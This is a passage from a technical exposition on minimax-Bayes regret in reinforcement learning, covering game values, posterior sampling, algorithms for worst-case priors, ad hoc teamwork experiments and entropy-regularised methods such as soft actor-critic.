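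In the one-step problem with a uniform prior, A has a Bayesian regret of 5. The Bayes act, B, has a Bayesian regret of 4.5, so A's shortfall is 0.5. The table gives the same split for two other policies. Adding a policy's shortfall to the value in the second column gives its Bayesian regret.

| Probability of environment 1 | Bayesian regret of the Bayes policy | Shortfall of the minimax mixture | Shortfall of always B |
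|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.526 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.24 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.74 | 9 |

For a fixed prior, the policy that minimises one kind of regret also minimises the other, because the loss from not knowing the environment doesn't depend on the policy. The shortfall measures how much an agent loses by using a wrong prior or by computing its policy only approximately. For example, B is the Bayes act under a uniform prior, but if environment 1 actually has probability 0.75, an agent that knew this would do better by 4.25.

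### Which of these games have a value

Suppose first that the agent commits to a policy and Nature sees it. Nature can then maximize the Bayesian regret by choosing the single worst MDP, as the first section explained. This choice also maximizes the shortfall, because the shortfall is at most the Bayesian regret and equals it when the prior puts all its probability on one MDP, where the Bayes policy is the optimal policy for that MDP. The two games therefore have the same upper value, which is 4.74 in the one-step problem. This argument requires that Nature be allowed to choose such a prior.

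The games differ if Nature commits first. An agent that sees the prior can follow the Bayes policy for that prior, which has no shortfall, so the lower value of the shortfall game is zero. The upper value is above zero unless a single policy is optimal in every MDP, so the shortfall game usually has no value. The best expected reward under a known prior is a convex function of the prior, which makes the shortfall convex in Nature's choice. The usual minimax theorem does not apply because it requires the shortfall to be concave in that choice.

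Bayesian regret does not have this problem. With finitely many MDPs, states, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic adaptive policies. If the agent draws policy d with probability σ(d), its Bayesian regret is

Σ Σ β(μ) σ(d) [U*(μ) − U(d, μ)], summed over MDPs and policies,

which is linear in β and in σ separately. Von Neumann's theorem then guarantees that the game has a value. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, show that this remains true if the rewards are random, as long as regret is bounded.

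*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014), an earlier paper on the same game, suggests limiting Nature to priors that agree with something the agent has observed. Under each allowed prior, the average of some statistic of the MDP, such as how often an optimal policy visits each state, must equal a given value. This is Gamma-minimax applied to environments. If a Bayes policy's loss in each MDP is a linear function of the statistic, its expected loss is the same under every allowed prior. The proof for a die with a known mean used the same argument.

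### The Bayes policy for the worst prior

As in the one-step problem, a Bayes policy for the least favourable prior need not be minimax, and with more steps it can be much worse. With 10 steps, the least favourable probability of environment 1 is p = 100/109. "Never try B" and "try B at once" are then both Bayes policies with a Bayesian regret of 8.26, but their worst-case regrets are 100 and 9 respectively. A planning program given this prior could return either policy, depending on how it breaks ties. If rounding pushed p slightly above 100/109, the program would return "never try B".

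Such ties are common in this setting. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the Bayesian regret of the Bayes policy is a piecewise linear function of the prior. It usually peaks at a corner where two or more pieces meet. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis point out that, for this reason, there may be no deterministic policy with equal regret in every MDP. If the Bayes policy for the worst-case prior is unique, it is minimax. Otherwise the agent may need to mix several Bayes policies.

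In the 10-step problem, the minimax policy tries B at the first step with probability 100/109 and otherwise never tries it. Its regret is 8.26 in both environments. The agent has to remember the result of this random choice, because if it randomised again at each step, it would almost certainly try B eventually, and its regret in environment 1 would rise to nearly 9.

Without randomisation, the best guarantee is 9, but Nature can still secure only 8.26 by moving first. Because of this gap, the game has no value when restricted to deterministic policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that this is generally true.

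### Infinitely many environments

The finite theorem does not cover the most natural problem, an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, because those probabilities can take infinitely many values. Some games with infinitely many environments have no value. Suppose that, for each positive integer n, environment n pays 1 if the agent names a number of at least n and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees Nature's prior can name a number that is almost certainly at least n, so the lower value of the regret is 0. But if the agent commits first, even to a random choice, Nature can pick an n that is almost certainly higher than the agent's number, so the upper value is 1.

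This cannot happen in a bandit problem with finitely many actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among k actions after an adversary has fixed the outcome of every round. Each choice incurs a loss, but the learner may see only an indirect signal of it. Regret is measured against the best single action for the whole sequence. With no restrictions on the possible outcomes or signals, they prove that the minimax regret equals the highest Bayesian regret that Nature can force with a prior on finitely many outcome sequences.

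The proof again treats a stochastic policy as a mixture of deterministic ones. The set of these mixtures is compact, which roughly means that a sequence of mixtures cannot drift towards something outside the set. A theorem by Maurice Sion then allows the order of moves to be swapped. The theorem requires only one of the two players to have a compact set of choices, but in the number-naming game neither player has one.

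Lattimore and Szepesvári use the theorem to turn average-case bounds into worst-case ones. If, for every prior, some policy has a Bayesian regret of at most r, then the minimax regret is also at most r. For a bandit with k actions and n rounds, they obtain a bound of √(2kn), half the best previous one. This is about 447 for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds. The argument proves that a policy with this guarantee exists but doesn't identify it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) contains a similar minimax theorem for bandits whose reward probabilities change over time, assuming finitely many possible outcomes.

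In Lattimore and Szepesvári's problem, the learner's actions do not affect later outcomes, whereas an agent in an MDP influences which states it reaches. Bongole and colleagues prove a theorem that covers MDPs by making Nature's set of choices compact instead. The set of possible environments must be compact, each policy's regret must vary continuously with the environment, and regret must be bounded. The states and actions may be continuous. Under these conditions, if Nature may use any prior, the game has a value and a worst-case prior exists, although the agent may only be able to approach the minimax regret.

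These conditions hold for the set of all MDPs with given finite sets of states and actions, known rewards and a fixed number of steps, because the possible transition probabilities form a closed and bounded set and each policy's expected reward is a polynomial in them. At least one worst-case prior puts all its weight on finitely many MDPs. This is because the prior affects the game only through the average regret of each deterministic policy. There are finitely many of these averages, and a prior on finitely many MDPs can reproduce them all.

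Kleine Buening and colleagues had left open whether the game has a value for infinite families of priors, such as the family of Dirichlet-product priors. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. A Dirichlet-product prior gives each state and action its own independent Dirichlet distribution over next states. Bongole and colleagues' theorem does not cover this family, because a mixture of two Dirichlet-product priors is usually not a Dirichlet product.

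Requiring independence can leave the game without a value. For example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a route through two gates, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. If neither gate ever gives a reward, taking the route has a regret of 1. If both always do, refusing it has a regret of 1. Without the independence requirement, Nature's best prior gives these two cases equal weight, and the value of the game is 1/2. If Nature must treat the gates as independent and moves first, it can secure at most 1/4, as with the two machines in the previous section. But an agent that moves first cannot guarantee less than 1/2, because independent Dirichlet priors can concentrate arbitrarily closely around any single environment. A search for the worst Dirichlet-product prior can therefore underestimate the regret that the agent should guard against.

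### Posterior sampling

Computing a Bayes policy is usually impractical because there are so many adaptive policies. Posterior sampling is a popular shortcut for an agent that faces the same unknown MDP in repeated episodes. Before each episode, the agent draws one MDP from its current posterior and follows an optimal policy for that MDP until the episode ends.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, consider MDPs with S states, m actions and H steps per episode, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the rules may differ from step to step. Over K episodes, the minimax regret in this setting eventually grows like √(SmH³K), ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove that, for every prior, the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most of the order

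√(SmH³K) + S²mH²,

again ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier bound for arbitrary priors, in MDPs with the same rules at every step, exceeded the minimax rate by a factor of √(SH), which is 10 in a problem with 10 states and 10 steps. Sharper bounds required assumptions such as independent Dirichlet priors. Those could not settle what happens against Nature's worst prior, which may link the unknowns.

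The proof relies on the fact that, given everything observed so far, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same distribution, so the best achievable reward is the same on average in both. The expected regret in an episode is then the expected difference between what the agent's policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one. This prediction error shrinks as the agent collects data. The difficulty is that an error in the sampled transition probabilities also distorts the values of the states they lead to. Goo and Hong handle this by comparing both MDPs with the transition frequencies observed so far.

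The second term of the bound matters in practice. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound is 200√K + 40,000, and the first term exceeds the second only after 40,000 episodes. Since no policy can lose more than 10 per episode, the bound gives no information before about 5,500 episodes. Constants and logarithms would change these numbers. Goo and Hong also assume that the agent can draw exactly from its posterior, which may be difficult for a complicated prior.

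Their result is "minimax" because it holds for every prior, but the agent must use the same prior from which Nature draws the MDP. The result does not bound the regret of posterior sampling in each single MDP. Actions A and B illustrate the difference if each episode has one step. The agent samples environment 2 with probability 1 − p in each episode, and tries B the first time it does. Over an unlimited number of episodes, its expected regret is 9 in environment 1 and 10p/(1 − p) in environment 2. The Bayesian regret is 19p, which never exceeds 19, but with p = 0.99 the regret in environment 2 is 990.

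Using the least favourable prior does not solve this problem. With 100 episodes, that prior gives environment 1 a probability of 0.991. Posterior sampling then has a Bayesian regret of about 11.1, not far above the value of 8.92, but its regret in environment 2 is about 660. A uniform prior works much better, with a regret of at most 9 in environment 1 and 10 in environment 2. More generally, under a uniform prior over n MDPs, the regret in any one of them is at most n times the Bayesian regret, since regrets cannot be negative. This bound is weak when n is large.

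Together with the minimax theorem, Goo and Hong's bound implies that a single policy achieves the same rate in every MDP. Such policies were already known. Goo and Hong cite UCBVI, a 2017 algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions the agent has seldom tried, and modified forms of posterior sampling that also attain minimax regret. Their theorem does not establish whether ordinary posterior sampling with a standard prior has low regret in every MDP.

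## Computing minimax-Bayes policies and testing them

The existence theorems guarantee a minimax policy without showing how to find one. With actions A and B, only two policies mattered, and one equation gave the right mixture. Most problems have far too many policies to solve this way, so researchers use algorithms that adjust the agent's policy and Nature's prior step by step.

### Multiplicative weights

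Androulakis and Dimitrakakis adapt a method from the theory of learning from expert advice. It needs a finite list of N policies, a finite list of MDPs, rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and a learning rate ℓ of at most 1/2. Every policy starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Divide each weight by the total, to get a probability for each policy.
2. Find the prior that is worst for an agent who draws a policy with these probabilities. A single MDP is always enough.
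3. Calculate the expected reward U of every policy under that prior.
4. Multiply each policy's weight by 1 + ℓU.

Policies that do well against Nature's latest prior therefore become more likely. After K rounds with ℓ = √(log N / K), the agent's average reward per round is within 2√(log N / K) of what the best single policy on the list would have earned against the same sequence of priors.

It follows that the agent's average play is close to minimax. Suppose the algorithm's reward is minus the regret, and let V be the value of the game and ε the guaranteed gap. The frequencies with which Nature picked each MDP form a prior. Some policy has Bayesian regret at most V under that prior, because V is the most Nature can force by moving first. The agent's average regret over the rounds is therefore at most V + ε. Now take the policy that draws a round at random and plays as the agent did in that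 round. Its regret in any MDP is the average of the agent's regret in that MDP over the rounds. Nature picked the MDP with the highest regret in each round, so the policy's worst-case regret is also at most V + ε. By a similar argument, every policy has Bayesian regret at least V − ε under the prior formed by Nature's frequencies.

The one-step problem with A and B illustrates this. A common variant of the algorithm multiplies each weight by exp(−η × regret), which is almost the same when η is small. With η = 0.01, play settles from the third round into a 19-round cycle in which Nature picks environment 1 ten times and environment 2 nine times. These frequencies, 10/19 and 9/19, are exactly the least favourable prior. The agent's probability of playing A moves between 0.450 and 0.495 and averages 0.4726, compared with the minimax probability of 0.4737. The average policy has a worst-case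 regret of 4.75, compared with the minimax value of 4.74, but the policy in a single round can have a worst-case regret as high as 4.95.

The obstacle is usually the number of policies to evaluate in each round, rather than the number of rounds. The problem in the previous section with two states, two actions and five steps has N = 2³¹ deterministic adaptive policies. Since log N is only 21.5, about 860,000 rounds reduce the gap to 0.01, but each round requires evaluating 2.1 billion policies. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis suggest estimating the rewards by simulation, which adds the estimation errors to the bound and still requires a weight for every policy. For infinitely many MDPs, they suggest a grid. They concluded in 2014 that there did not appear to be a useful procedure for larger problems.

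### Entropy as a computational device

Let Gᵢ be the total regret of policy i over the rounds so far. The exponential variant draws policy i with a probability proportional to exp(−ηGᵢ). By the Lagrange calculation used earlier for the die, these are the probabilities qᵢ that minimise

Σ qᵢ Gᵢ − (1/η) H(q),

where H(q) is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice among policies. Multiplicative weights is therefore an entropy-regularised method, and 1/η is its temperature.

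The entropy term keeps the agent from overreacting. Without it, the agent would always play the policy with the lowest total regret so far, and Nature would reply with the environment where that policy does badly. In the example, the agent's regret would be 9 or 10 in every round, about twice the value of the game, although the frequencies of A and B would still approach the minimax ones.

This entropy concerns the agent's own policies, not its beliefs about the world. The equal starting weights do not imply that all environments or policies are equally good, and any other positive starting weights would eventually lead to the same guarantee. The entropy term also matters less over time, because total regret grows in proportion to K while 1/η grows only like √K. In a long run, the average policy therefore approaches a minimax policy, whether or not that policy has high entropy. In the 10-step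 problem, the minimax policy tries B with probability 100/109, and the entropy of that choice is about 0.41 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

### Gradient descent-ascent

Using a policy with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, removes the need to list policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues start with an arbitrary policy, an arbitrary prior and a step size for each. In every iteration, they draw some MDPs from the current prior and use them to estimate two gradients of the Bayesian regret. They then move the policy's parameters a small step to lower the regret and the prior a small step to raise it.

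For a finite list of MDPs, the derivative with respect to an MDP's weight is the policy's regret in that MDP, so the prior shifts towards MDPs where the policy has high regret. If the new weights are not valid probabilities, the algorithm replaces them with the nearest ones that are. It returns one policy-prior pair at random from all those it has visited.

The last pair may be no better than the others. In the one-step problem, let q be the probability of playing A and p the probability of environment 1. The derivatives of the expected regret are 10 − 19p with respect to q and 9 − 19q with respect to p. Adjusting q and p directly with equal step sizes makes the pair circle the solution, q = 9/19 and p = 10/19, and move slightly further from it with each step.

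Kleine Buening and colleagues obtain a guarantee for finitely many MDPs, a fixed horizon and a softmax policy. A softmax policy has an adjustable score for each action after each history and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. With suitable step sizes, the algorithm approximately finds a stationary point of a smoothed version of the worst-case regret. At a stationary point, small changes to the policy hardly reduce the worst-case regret. This guarantee is weaker than the one for multiplicative weights because a very different policy might still be better.

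The bound on the number of iterations is also very large. For long horizons, it grows as about the tenth power of the horizon length, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by about 1,000. Halving the permitted error multiplies it by 64 to 256, depending on how noisy the gradient estimates are. The algorithm may be much faster in practice, but the theory does not guarantee this.

### Cutting planes

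Kleine Buening and colleagues' other algorithm searches for the least favourable prior directly. It requires a finite list of MDPs and a program that computes the Bayes policy for any given prior. At first, every prior on the list of MDPs is a candidate. At each step, the algorithm queries a prior near the centre of the remaining candidates, computes its Bayes policy and calculates that policy's regret in each MDP. It uses these regrets to discard every candidate under which the policy has lower expected regret than under the queried prior. None of the discarded candidates can be least favourable, because the Bayes policy for each would have expected regret at least as low.

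With two MDPs, this amounts to repeatedly halving an interval. For A and B, the first query is p = 0.5, where the Bayes act is B. Its expected regret, 9p, rises with p, so the worst prior must lie above 0.5. At the next query, 0.75, the Bayes act is A, which rules out everything above 0.75. After six queries, only the priors between 0.516 and 0.531 remain, including the correct value of about 0.526.

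With more MDPs, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. The space of priors over 16 MDPs has 15 dimensions, so narrowing the candidates tenfold in every direction reduces their volume by a factor of 10¹⁵. That takes at most about 85 cuts. Most of the computation goes into finding a Bayes policy for each cut, which is practical only for short horizons.

The algorithm returns a prior and a Bayes policy for it, and the previous section showed how bad such a policy can be. Getting the minimax policy requires collecting the Bayes policies that tie at the worst prior and mixing them so that no MDP has a regret above the value. In the example, queries below 10/19 returned B and queries above it returned A. The correct mixture again plays A with probability 9/19.

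An approximate planner can replace the exact one. If its policies are always within ε of optimal, then under the prior that is worst for the planner, the exact Bayes policy's regret is at least V − ε, where V is its maximum over all priors. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that this prior will be close to the least favourable one if the Bayes policy's regret is a strongly curved function of the prior. But with finitely many deterministic policies that function is piecewise linear, so the two priors may be far apart even when the Bayes policy's regret is almost the same under both.

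### Bandits with unknown chances of reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues first searched for worst-case priors in a bandit problem where each arm pays 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. They searched over independent Beta priors on the arms. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that when the priors are independent, the Bayes policy assigns each arm an index based on that arm's own history and always plays the arm with the highest index. This makes the Bayes policy easy to approximate for any prior in the search.

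With two arms, they fixed one arm's prior and varied the other's. Regret was high when the two priors had the same mean, and appeared highest when the priors were identical. Priors with smaller parameters, which carry less information, also tended to produce more regret.

When they let both priors vary with γ = 0.9, the worst prior was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm. This is slightly more spread out than the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.31 instead of 0.29. Beta(0, 0), under which each arm either always pays or never does, is even more spread out, but it is not the worst prior because such arms are too easy to learn about. The agent would play one arm, stay if it paid and switch if it did not. It would lose one payout only if the first arm never paid and the second always did, so its expected regret would be at most 1/4.

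The worst-case parameters increased with the discount factor and with the number of arms. A higher discount factor gives the agent longer to benefit from what it learns. The worst-case prior then puts the arms' chances closer to 1/2, just as it did when the forecaster who estimated a coin's bias could see more tosses. So no single worst-case prior could replace the uniform one as a default. The search considered only independent priors, so it might have missed worse ones that link the arms, such as a prior under which exactly one arm is good.

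### Small sets of MDPs

The next experiments used random MDPs with a horizon of five steps, short enough to compute Bayes policies exactly. The agent starts in the first state and earns a reward of 1 each time it takes a particular action in the last state. With two MDPs, the results matched the theory. The Bayes policy's regret peaked at a prior where two Bayes policies tied, and the minimax policy had the same regret in both MDPs.

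Kleine Buening and colleagues also plotted the regret of posterior sampling, which was a smooth quadratic curve. The one-step problem with A and B shows why it is quadratic. Posterior sampling chooses the wrong action only if the environment it draws differs from the true one, so its expected regret is 9p(1 − p) + 10p(1 − p), or 19p(1 − p).

They then generated five sets of 16 MDPs, with a discount factor of 0.9. For each set they compared the worst-case regret of the minimax policy with that of the Bayes policy for the uniform prior, and they describe the minimax policy as significantly better. A minimax policy has the lowest worst-case regret by definition, but the experiment shows that the difference is substantial in randomly generated problems, and not just in examples chosen to make the uniform prior perform badly. They did not measure how much regret the minimax policy adds on average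 under the uniform prior, which also matters when choosing between the two.

### Five-state MDPs with Dirichlet priors

The most ambitious experiment in the 2023 paper used MDPs with five states, two actions, 1,000 steps and unknown transition probabilities. Nature chose a Dirichlet-product prior, the agent chose a softmax policy that depends on the history, and gradient descent-ascent adjusted both. To update Nature's prior, the algorithm draws MDPs from it, measures the policy's regret in each, and changes the Dirichlet parameters to make high-regret MDPs more likely.

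No convergence guarantee covers this case. The regret is neither convex in the policy's parameters nor concave in the prior's, and a game restricted to Dirichlet-product priors may not have a value. So the policy the algorithm found is at best an approximate minimax policy.

Kleine Buening and colleagues compared it with two other adaptive policies, one trained to do well under the uniform prior and the other under the worst-case prior that the algorithm had found. They tested all three on six priors:

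- the uniform prior
- the worst-case prior found by the algorithm
- two priors in between these
- an approximately uniform prior over deterministic MDPs, in which each action always leads to the same next state
- certainty of the Chain, a standard test problem from 2000.

They judged the approximate minimax policy to be the most robust overall across the six priors. This is more informative than the comparison with 16 MDPs, because the result does not follow from the definition of a minimax policy. The policy's advantage over the one trained on the worst-case prior also supports the warning that a policy that does well against that prior need not be minimax. Still, six priors are a small sample, and four of them are the uniform prior, the prior found in training and two mixtures of them. The deterministic MDPs and the Chain are more demanding tests for a policy with no theoretical guarantee.

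### Teamwork with unknown partners

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that must cooperate with partners it has never met. Each combination of partners makes the task behave differently, so one can treat each combination as a separate environment. Nature chooses a distribution over these combinations, which include teams made up entirely of copies of the agent. The usual practice is to train on a uniform distribution over a pool of partners. Adding ten copies of one partner to the pool changes that distribution and can therefore change the trained policy, but the minimax policy would stay the same.

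Villin and colleagues trained one policy to maximise its worst-case payoff and another to minimise its worst-case regret. They compared these with a policy trained on the uniform distribution, one trained by self-play (only with copies of itself), one trained by fictitious play (with its own past versions) and one that acts at random.

The first task was a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for three rounds. In each round, the players got 4 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. The training pool contained nine simple strategies, such as always defecting and tit-for-tat. The new partners were 512 random variations on these strategies.

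| Training method | Average payoff, known partners | Worst payoff, known partners | Worst regret, known partners | Average payoff, new partners | Worst regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 4.35 |
| Uniform distribution | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 9.96 |
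| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 9.65 |
| Random actions | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 5.20 |

With known partners, each of the first three policies was best at what it had trained for. The policy that guards against a low payoff defects most of the time, because its worst partner always defects and no policy can earn more than 3 with such a partner. But two copies of a policy that always defects earn 3 each where two cooperators would earn 12, a regret of 9. Training against the worst partner also gave this policy almost no experience of cooperation, and Villin and colleagues observe that it has not learned how to respond when its partner cooperates. They suggest that another policy could have the same worst-case payoff and do better elsewhere, so solving the minimax problem does not always produce a sensible policy.

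The policy trained on regret is a better test of the minimax-regret approach. With new partners, its worst-case regret was 23 percent lower than that of the policy trained on the uniform distribution, while its average payoff was only slightly lower (7.96 versus 8.07). The policy trained on the uniform distribution had a higher worst-case regret than random actions.

Villin and colleagues prove a bound for new partners who resemble known ones. If every new partner's action probabilities differ in total by less than ε from those of some known partner, the worst-case regret rises by less than εT² times the largest reward in one step, where T is the number of rounds. In this experiment, the limit is 0.5 × 9 × 5 = 22.5. No player can earn more than 15 in three rounds, so the bound is uninformative here. The small observed rise, from 3.79 to 4.35, is an empirical result that the bound does not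 guarantee.

The second task was a cooking game in which two players prepare tomato soup in a small kitchen and each get 20 points for every soup they deliver. The agents were neural networks with memory and a partial view of the kitchen. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners who varied in selfishness and risk aversion, and a separate group of ten for testing. They also used partners from Melting Pot, a published suite of tests for multi-agent learning. The table shows averages over two kitchens and three training runs.

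| Training method | New partners: average score | New partners: lowest score | New partners: highest estimated regret | Melting Pot: average score | Melting Pot: lowest score | Melting Pot: highest estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Uniform distribution | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
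| Fictitious play | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 | 294.8 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 101.2 | 29.0 | 293.4 |
| Random actions | 32.2 | 0.0 | 445.0 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 307.3 |

Both minimax methods did much better than uniform training, even on average, but this cannot all be due to robustness. Uniform training should produce the highest average score on the training partners, because it maximises that average. But it scored 209.7, while training on the worst-case payoff scored 266.9. Uniform training had therefore not come close to its optimum within the 40 million steps allowed. In one kitchen, its lowest score on the training partners stayed near zero throughout.

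Villin and colleagues suggest that a shifting distribution of partners works like a curriculum, exposing the agent to varied situations and speeding up learning. That is a practical reason to train this way, separate from the case for minimax policies. A uniform prior might look better with more training or a better learning algorithm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all the calculations were exact, average payoffs with new partners differed little. Compared with uniform training, training on the worst-case payoff raised the average from 8.07 to 8.34, and training on regret lowered it slightly.

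The choice of partners probably matters too. Three older agents from the Melting Pot benchmark trained for 25 times as many steps without these training partners, and averaged between 79 and 102 on the Melting Pot tests. Even uniform training on the new pool reached 172, although the settings were not identical.

### Choosing training environments by regret

Researchers who train one agent for many environments must also choose which distribution of environments to train on. Villin and colleagues describe several alternatives to a uniform distribution. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues let an adversary disturb the environment during training to lower the agent's reward. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed choosing environments where the agent's regret is high, which avoids environments that no agent could solve. In 2021, Minqi Jiang and colleagues favoured environments where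 the agent predicted its own rewards poorly, and found that agents learned from fewer samples and generalised better.

These methods are closely related to gradient descent-ascent, with the training distribution acting as the prior. But computing true regret requires knowing the best achievable reward in each environment, which is usually unknown, so the methods have to estimate it or use a substitute.

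In the cooking game, Villin and colleagues estimated the best achievable score for each combination of partners by training a separate agent on it for 10 million steps. If that agent falls short of the best possible score, the estimated regret is too low by the same amount, and this error is likely to be largest where the task is hardest to learn. Suppose the best possible scores in two environments are 300 and 200, and the current policy scores 200 and 150, so the true regrets are 100 and 50. If the separate agent reaches only 220 in the first environment, the estimated regret there is 20, and Nature shifts its weight to the second environment, where the policy has less to gain.

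Villin and colleagues suspect that such errors are why training on regret did worse overall than training on the worst-case payoff, which doesn't need these estimates. The errors also affect the evaluation, since the regrets in the table for the cooking game rely on similar estimates.

An agent's prediction error can be high when its regret is zero, or zero when its regret is high. If every action gives a reward of 0 or 1 at the toss of a coin, the agent can never predict its rewards well, but its regret is zero because no policy does better. An agent that always plays A in environment 2 gets a reward of 0 every time and predicts this perfectly, yet its regret is 10 per step. A method that selects environments by prediction error would keep returning to the coin toss and neglect environment 2, where the agent has something to learn.

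Estimates also go out of date as the policy changes. If an algorithm has stopped sampling an environment, it will not detect when the agent starts to do badly there. To prevent this in the cooking game, Villin and colleagues made Nature pick a combination of partners at random 5 percent of the time.

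## How an entropy penalty changes a policy

Researchers in reinforcement learning often make an agent's choices more random by giving it a bonus for the entropy of its actions. A bonus with a fixed weight changes which policy is best, because its influence doesn't fade over a long run as the entropy term's does in multiplicative weights.

The usual objective is

J(π) = Σ E[r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s))], summed over steps,

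where π now stands for a policy instead of a prior. H(π(·|s)) is the entropy of the agent's action distribution in state s, and the temperature α is the weight of entropy relative to reward. In terms of loss, the agent minimises expected loss minus α times entropy, which penalises predictable policies.

### One decision

Suppose the agent acts only once. It chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π). Let

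π*(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(a)/α).

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = α log π*(a) + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

α log Z − α KL(π, π*), where KL(π, π*) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π*(a)).

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, and its value is α log Z. This policy is a softmax whose scores are the rewards divided by the temperature α. It has the same exponential form as Jaynes's distribution for the die, with 1/α in place of λ. Jaynes had to choose λ to match a known mean, but nothing in the decision problem determines α.

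For two arms with rewards of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the better arm a probability of e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.731.

| Temperature | Probability of the better arm | Probability of the worse arm | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.881 | 0.365 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.731 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 1.622 | 0.663 |
| Infinite (limit) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.693 |

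Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the policy, because only the difference between them matters. Multiplying both by 100 has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature α by 100. Switching the reward units from dollars to cents without changing α therefore makes the policy almost deterministic.

### Many decisions

With several decisions, the agent also has to consider the entropy it can collect later. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for action a plus everything the agent can expect afterwards, including entropy bonuses, and let V(s) be the value of state s before it acts. At the last step, Q is just the immediate reward, and the result for one decision applies. Working backwards from there, with a discount factor γ, gives the soft Bellman equations:

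Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state,

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), summed over actions,

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

In the ordinary Bellman equations, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). With n actions, the soft value is higher by at most α log n, and the difference disappears as α falls to zero.

Future entropy can change the agent's choice. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent must enter either a corridor with one exit, which has a reward of 2, or a room with ten exits, each with a reward of 0. At a temperature of α = 1, the corridor is worth 2 and the room is worth log 10 ≈ 2.30, so the agent enters the room with probability 10/(10 + e²) ≈ 0.575. The agent is more likely to enter the corridor only when α is below 2/log 10 ≈ 0.87.

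If the agent chooses among n actions at each of T undiscounted steps, it gives up at most αT log n in reward compared with the ordinary optimal policy. The agent maximizes reward plus α times entropy, and entropy is never negative here, so its total is at least the reward of the ordinary optimal policy. The reward it gives up is therefore at most α times its entropy, which is itself at most T log n.

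### Soft actor-critic

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, turned these equations into what became the standard algorithm of this kind, usually abbreviated to SAC. They designed it for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. One neural network, the actor, outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution over actions. Other networks, the critics, estimate Q and V. The algorithm repeats these steps:

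1. Act according to the current policy, and store the state, action, reward and next state in memory.
2. Draw a batch of past experiences from memory.
3. Move the estimate of V towards the average of Q − α log π(a|s), and the estimate of Q towards r + γV(s′).
4. Adjust the actor to reduce the KL divergence between its action distribution and the softmax distribution based on Q.

Haarnoja and colleagues proved that, with finitely many actions and exact calculations, alternating between evaluating and improving the policy converges to the best policy the actor can represent. The version with neural networks has no such guarantee. In their tests, it matched other methods on easy tasks and clearly beat them on hard ones, including a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions. The later *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) lists entropy as one of three main ingredients, along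 with separate actor and critic networks and the reuse of old data, so the results don't isolate the effect of entropy. A comparison on the humanoid task more nearly isolates it. Five runs of SAC gave similar results, while five runs of a deterministic variant without the entropy term varied widely.

SAC was sensitive to the scale of the rewards, as the softmax formula suggests. The policy stayed nearly uniform and learned little when rewards were too small, and it soon became nearly deterministic and got stuck when they were too large. Haarnoja and colleagues also found that, after training, always taking the mean action often gave better results than sampling from the policy.

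### The uniform default and duplicated actions

Let u be the uniform policy over n actions. Then

H(π) = log n − KL(π, u).

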